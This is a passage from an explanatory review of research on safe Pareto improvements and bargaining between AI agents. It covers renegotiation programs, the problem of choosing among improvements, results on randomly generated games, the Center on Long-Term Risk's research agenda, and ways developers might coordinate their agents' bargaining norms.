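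DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solved this problem by letting each program list many outcomes it would accept. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, nobody meets and both players get 0. Suppose that if they clash, player 1's program will accept any outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 from 1 to 3. Player 2's program does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome on both lists gives each player 1, so they meet in the third slot.

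Adding these outcomes does not make player 1 worse off. Player 1 can still get 3 if player 2 is generous, and player 2 has no new reason to hold out, because the new outcomes never give player 2 more than 1. The programs must be able to read each other's lists and adjust their own, because an outcome that helps against one counterpart could displace a better outcome against another.

Such programs guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. This result requires the players to be certain that nobody will withdraw an offer in response to the added outcomes. It also assumes that a player includes an outcome whenever doing so doesn't change its expected payoff. The players need a shared rule for choosing among outcomes that are on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to disagree about this rule, because each can get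 the same results under any rule by changing its list.

The value of the guarantee depends on how bad conflict is. If the two sides in the numerical example above divide 100 units, the worst efficient outcome for either is to get nothing, which is still 100 better than conflict. The guarantee therefore provides the whole improvement of 100*c*. In the ordinary demand game, where a clash already leaves both players with nothing, the guarantee adds nothing. It also adds nothing in the war where fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, because each would rather fight than surrender the whole territory. It helps only when conflict is worse for someone than complete surrender, as total nuclear war presumably would be.

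DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this in bargaining problems, even if the programs renegotiate for many rounds and must make progress in each. If each player believes that the other will probably offer almost everything in the last round, both make tiny concessions while they wait and finish barely above the guaranteed minimum. Whether they reach an efficient outcome, and which one, still depends on their beliefs.

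The assumption about punishment may also fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that agents might judge their counterparts by crude signs, because relying on detailed information could make them exploitable. An agent that refused to renegotiate might then bargain more aggressively against any agent that seemed willing to renegotiate. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* acknowledges that the readable programs that make renegotiation possible could also make aggressive commitments more attractive.

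### Choosing among the improvements

A game may have several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the *SPI selection problem*. It is less dangerous than the original dispute, because players who cannot agree on an improvement play the original game. They then lose the protection an improvement would have given them.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, measured how often this happens in 350,000 randomly generated two-player games. The table compares three methods: giving delegates altered goals, as Aliceland and Bobbesia did; playing token games; and playing token games with payments between the players. The last two columns cover only the games in which the players want different improvements. They show the average share of its largest possible gain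 that a player gets if the other player's favourite improvement or the Nash solution is chosen.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where players want different ones | Gain at the other's favourite | Gain at the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered goals | 6.4% | 0.2% | 46% | 82% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 3.2% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 8.4% | 9% | 62% |

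Payments make improvements available far more often, but they also give the players more to disagree about. Most of the improvements they add benefit only one player and leave the other no better or worse off, with no reason to object or to help. Real disputes do not have random payoffs, so these percentages are no guide to how often an improvement would exist between superintelligent agents. The comparison between methods is more informative, but it understates the difficulty of agreeing because it assumes that both players know how much each improvement is worth to the other.

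Sauerberg and Oesterheld also described a way to let an outsider make the prediction. In one version of Chicken, each player loses 9 if neither swerves, and every other outcome gives the two a combined payoff of 6. Before playing, the players sell a contract and split the price. They commit that if neither swerves, they will replace the crash with a harmless outcome worth 6 in total and pay the contract's holder 24. Each still ends up with −9 in that case, so their incentives do not change. A buyer who expected each player not to swerve one time in six would value the contract at about 0.67, and a sale at that price would raise the players' combined expected payoff from 5.33 to 6.

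The players gain from any positive price, so only the buyer has to estimate how likely a clash is. But the scheme fails if the players can bind themselves to aggressive strategies before the sale, because they could then raise the price by making a clash look more likely. The buyer must also have no influence on how the players act, and such a buyer may be hard to find for a contract on a war between superintelligent agents.

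### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts much of the sceptics' case. In its 2026 agenda, it predicts that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without human help, but it worries that earlier decisions by people or AI systems could make this impossible. For example, developers might forbid an AI from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by adding an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached.

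The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or reason badly about these improvements. It also plans to study which of developers' decisions carry that risk, and to prepare for handing some of the research to AI systems. It reported that the models it had tried were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of context, but it thought the range of tasks they could help with might soon grow quickly.

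The Center thinks its tests may show clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is uncertain how well evidence from current systems applies to future ones. Training based on the results could also have harmful side effects, such as making AI systems delay commitments that would have helped them cooperate. If the tests prove uninformative, the Center intends to put more effort into the other two parts of its agenda. This plan seems sensible, since reading a rule can reveal that it accidentally forbids surrogate goals, without any forecast of how a superintelligence would bargain.

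### Influencing which equilibrium agents reach

Safe Pareto improvements make clashes less harmful. Developers could also try to make clashes less likely, which requires some influence over how agents choose among equilibria. Torges suggests that developers agree on how their systems should make this choice before deploying them. They could adopt a common measure of joint welfare, similar training environments or the same written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could also agree on how their systems should form the prior beliefs that matter in a dispute. Developers could instead build one system together, so that no separate systems would have to bargain, but they would have to bargain over its goals themselves.

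Torges thinks developers might find it easier to agree on a bargaining rule than their more capable successors would. Developers know little about which rule would eventually favour them, but they can see that everyone would lose from a catastrophic conflict. Their problem is therefore closer to deciding which side of the road to drive on. This advantage could disappear as AI advisers help each developer work out which rule would benefit it.

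The success of such an agreement depends partly on how close the race between developers is when they choose their rules. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choice. In a close race, two developers may lock in incompatible rules at the same time, and if they release a series of systems, each may keep its own rules in the hope that the other will change. Success also depends on whether the agreed training produces the intended behaviour. In the cross-play experiments, separate runs of the same method sometimes produced incompatible agents, so developers would need to test their finished systems together.

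The attempt could also backfire. Torges considers a requirement to test each new system against existing ones, which would push later developers to make theirs compatible with the first. That would give every developer another reason to deploy first and might make the race more dangerous. Building a joint system might also speed up AI development in general.

*Norm-adaptive* agents need less agreement in advance because they can change their idea of a fair outcome during an encounter. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable welfare measures. If its partner departs from the expected plan, an agent first checks whether the partner is following a different measure. If so, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes the partner only if it concludes that the partner has defected. In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, these agents failed to coordinate only when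 their lists had no measure in common.

A developer using this method cannot predict whether the lists will overlap, because another developer writes the other list. A flexible agent can also be exploited. If player 1 prefers Bach but has an agent that accepts either outcome, and player 2's agent accepts only Stravinsky, the agents will settle on Stravinsky. Choosing the lists is therefore a game of Chicken, in which a developer who expects the other agent to be flexible gains by making its own agent rigid, but the agents clash if both developers do this. A developer can limit a flexible agent's losses by listing only measures that treat the players impartially, which rules out agreements that are unreasonable by every such measure.

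DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this kind of exploitation by adding only outcomes that give the other side no reason to hold out, but this restriction is also why their guarantee is so low. Greater flexibility requires some confidence that others will not take advantage of it. Developers could provide some of that confidence by agreeing to include one particular rule in every agent's list, even if they disagree about the rest. The agents could then fall back on that rule, though each developer would still prefer a rule that favours its own agent.
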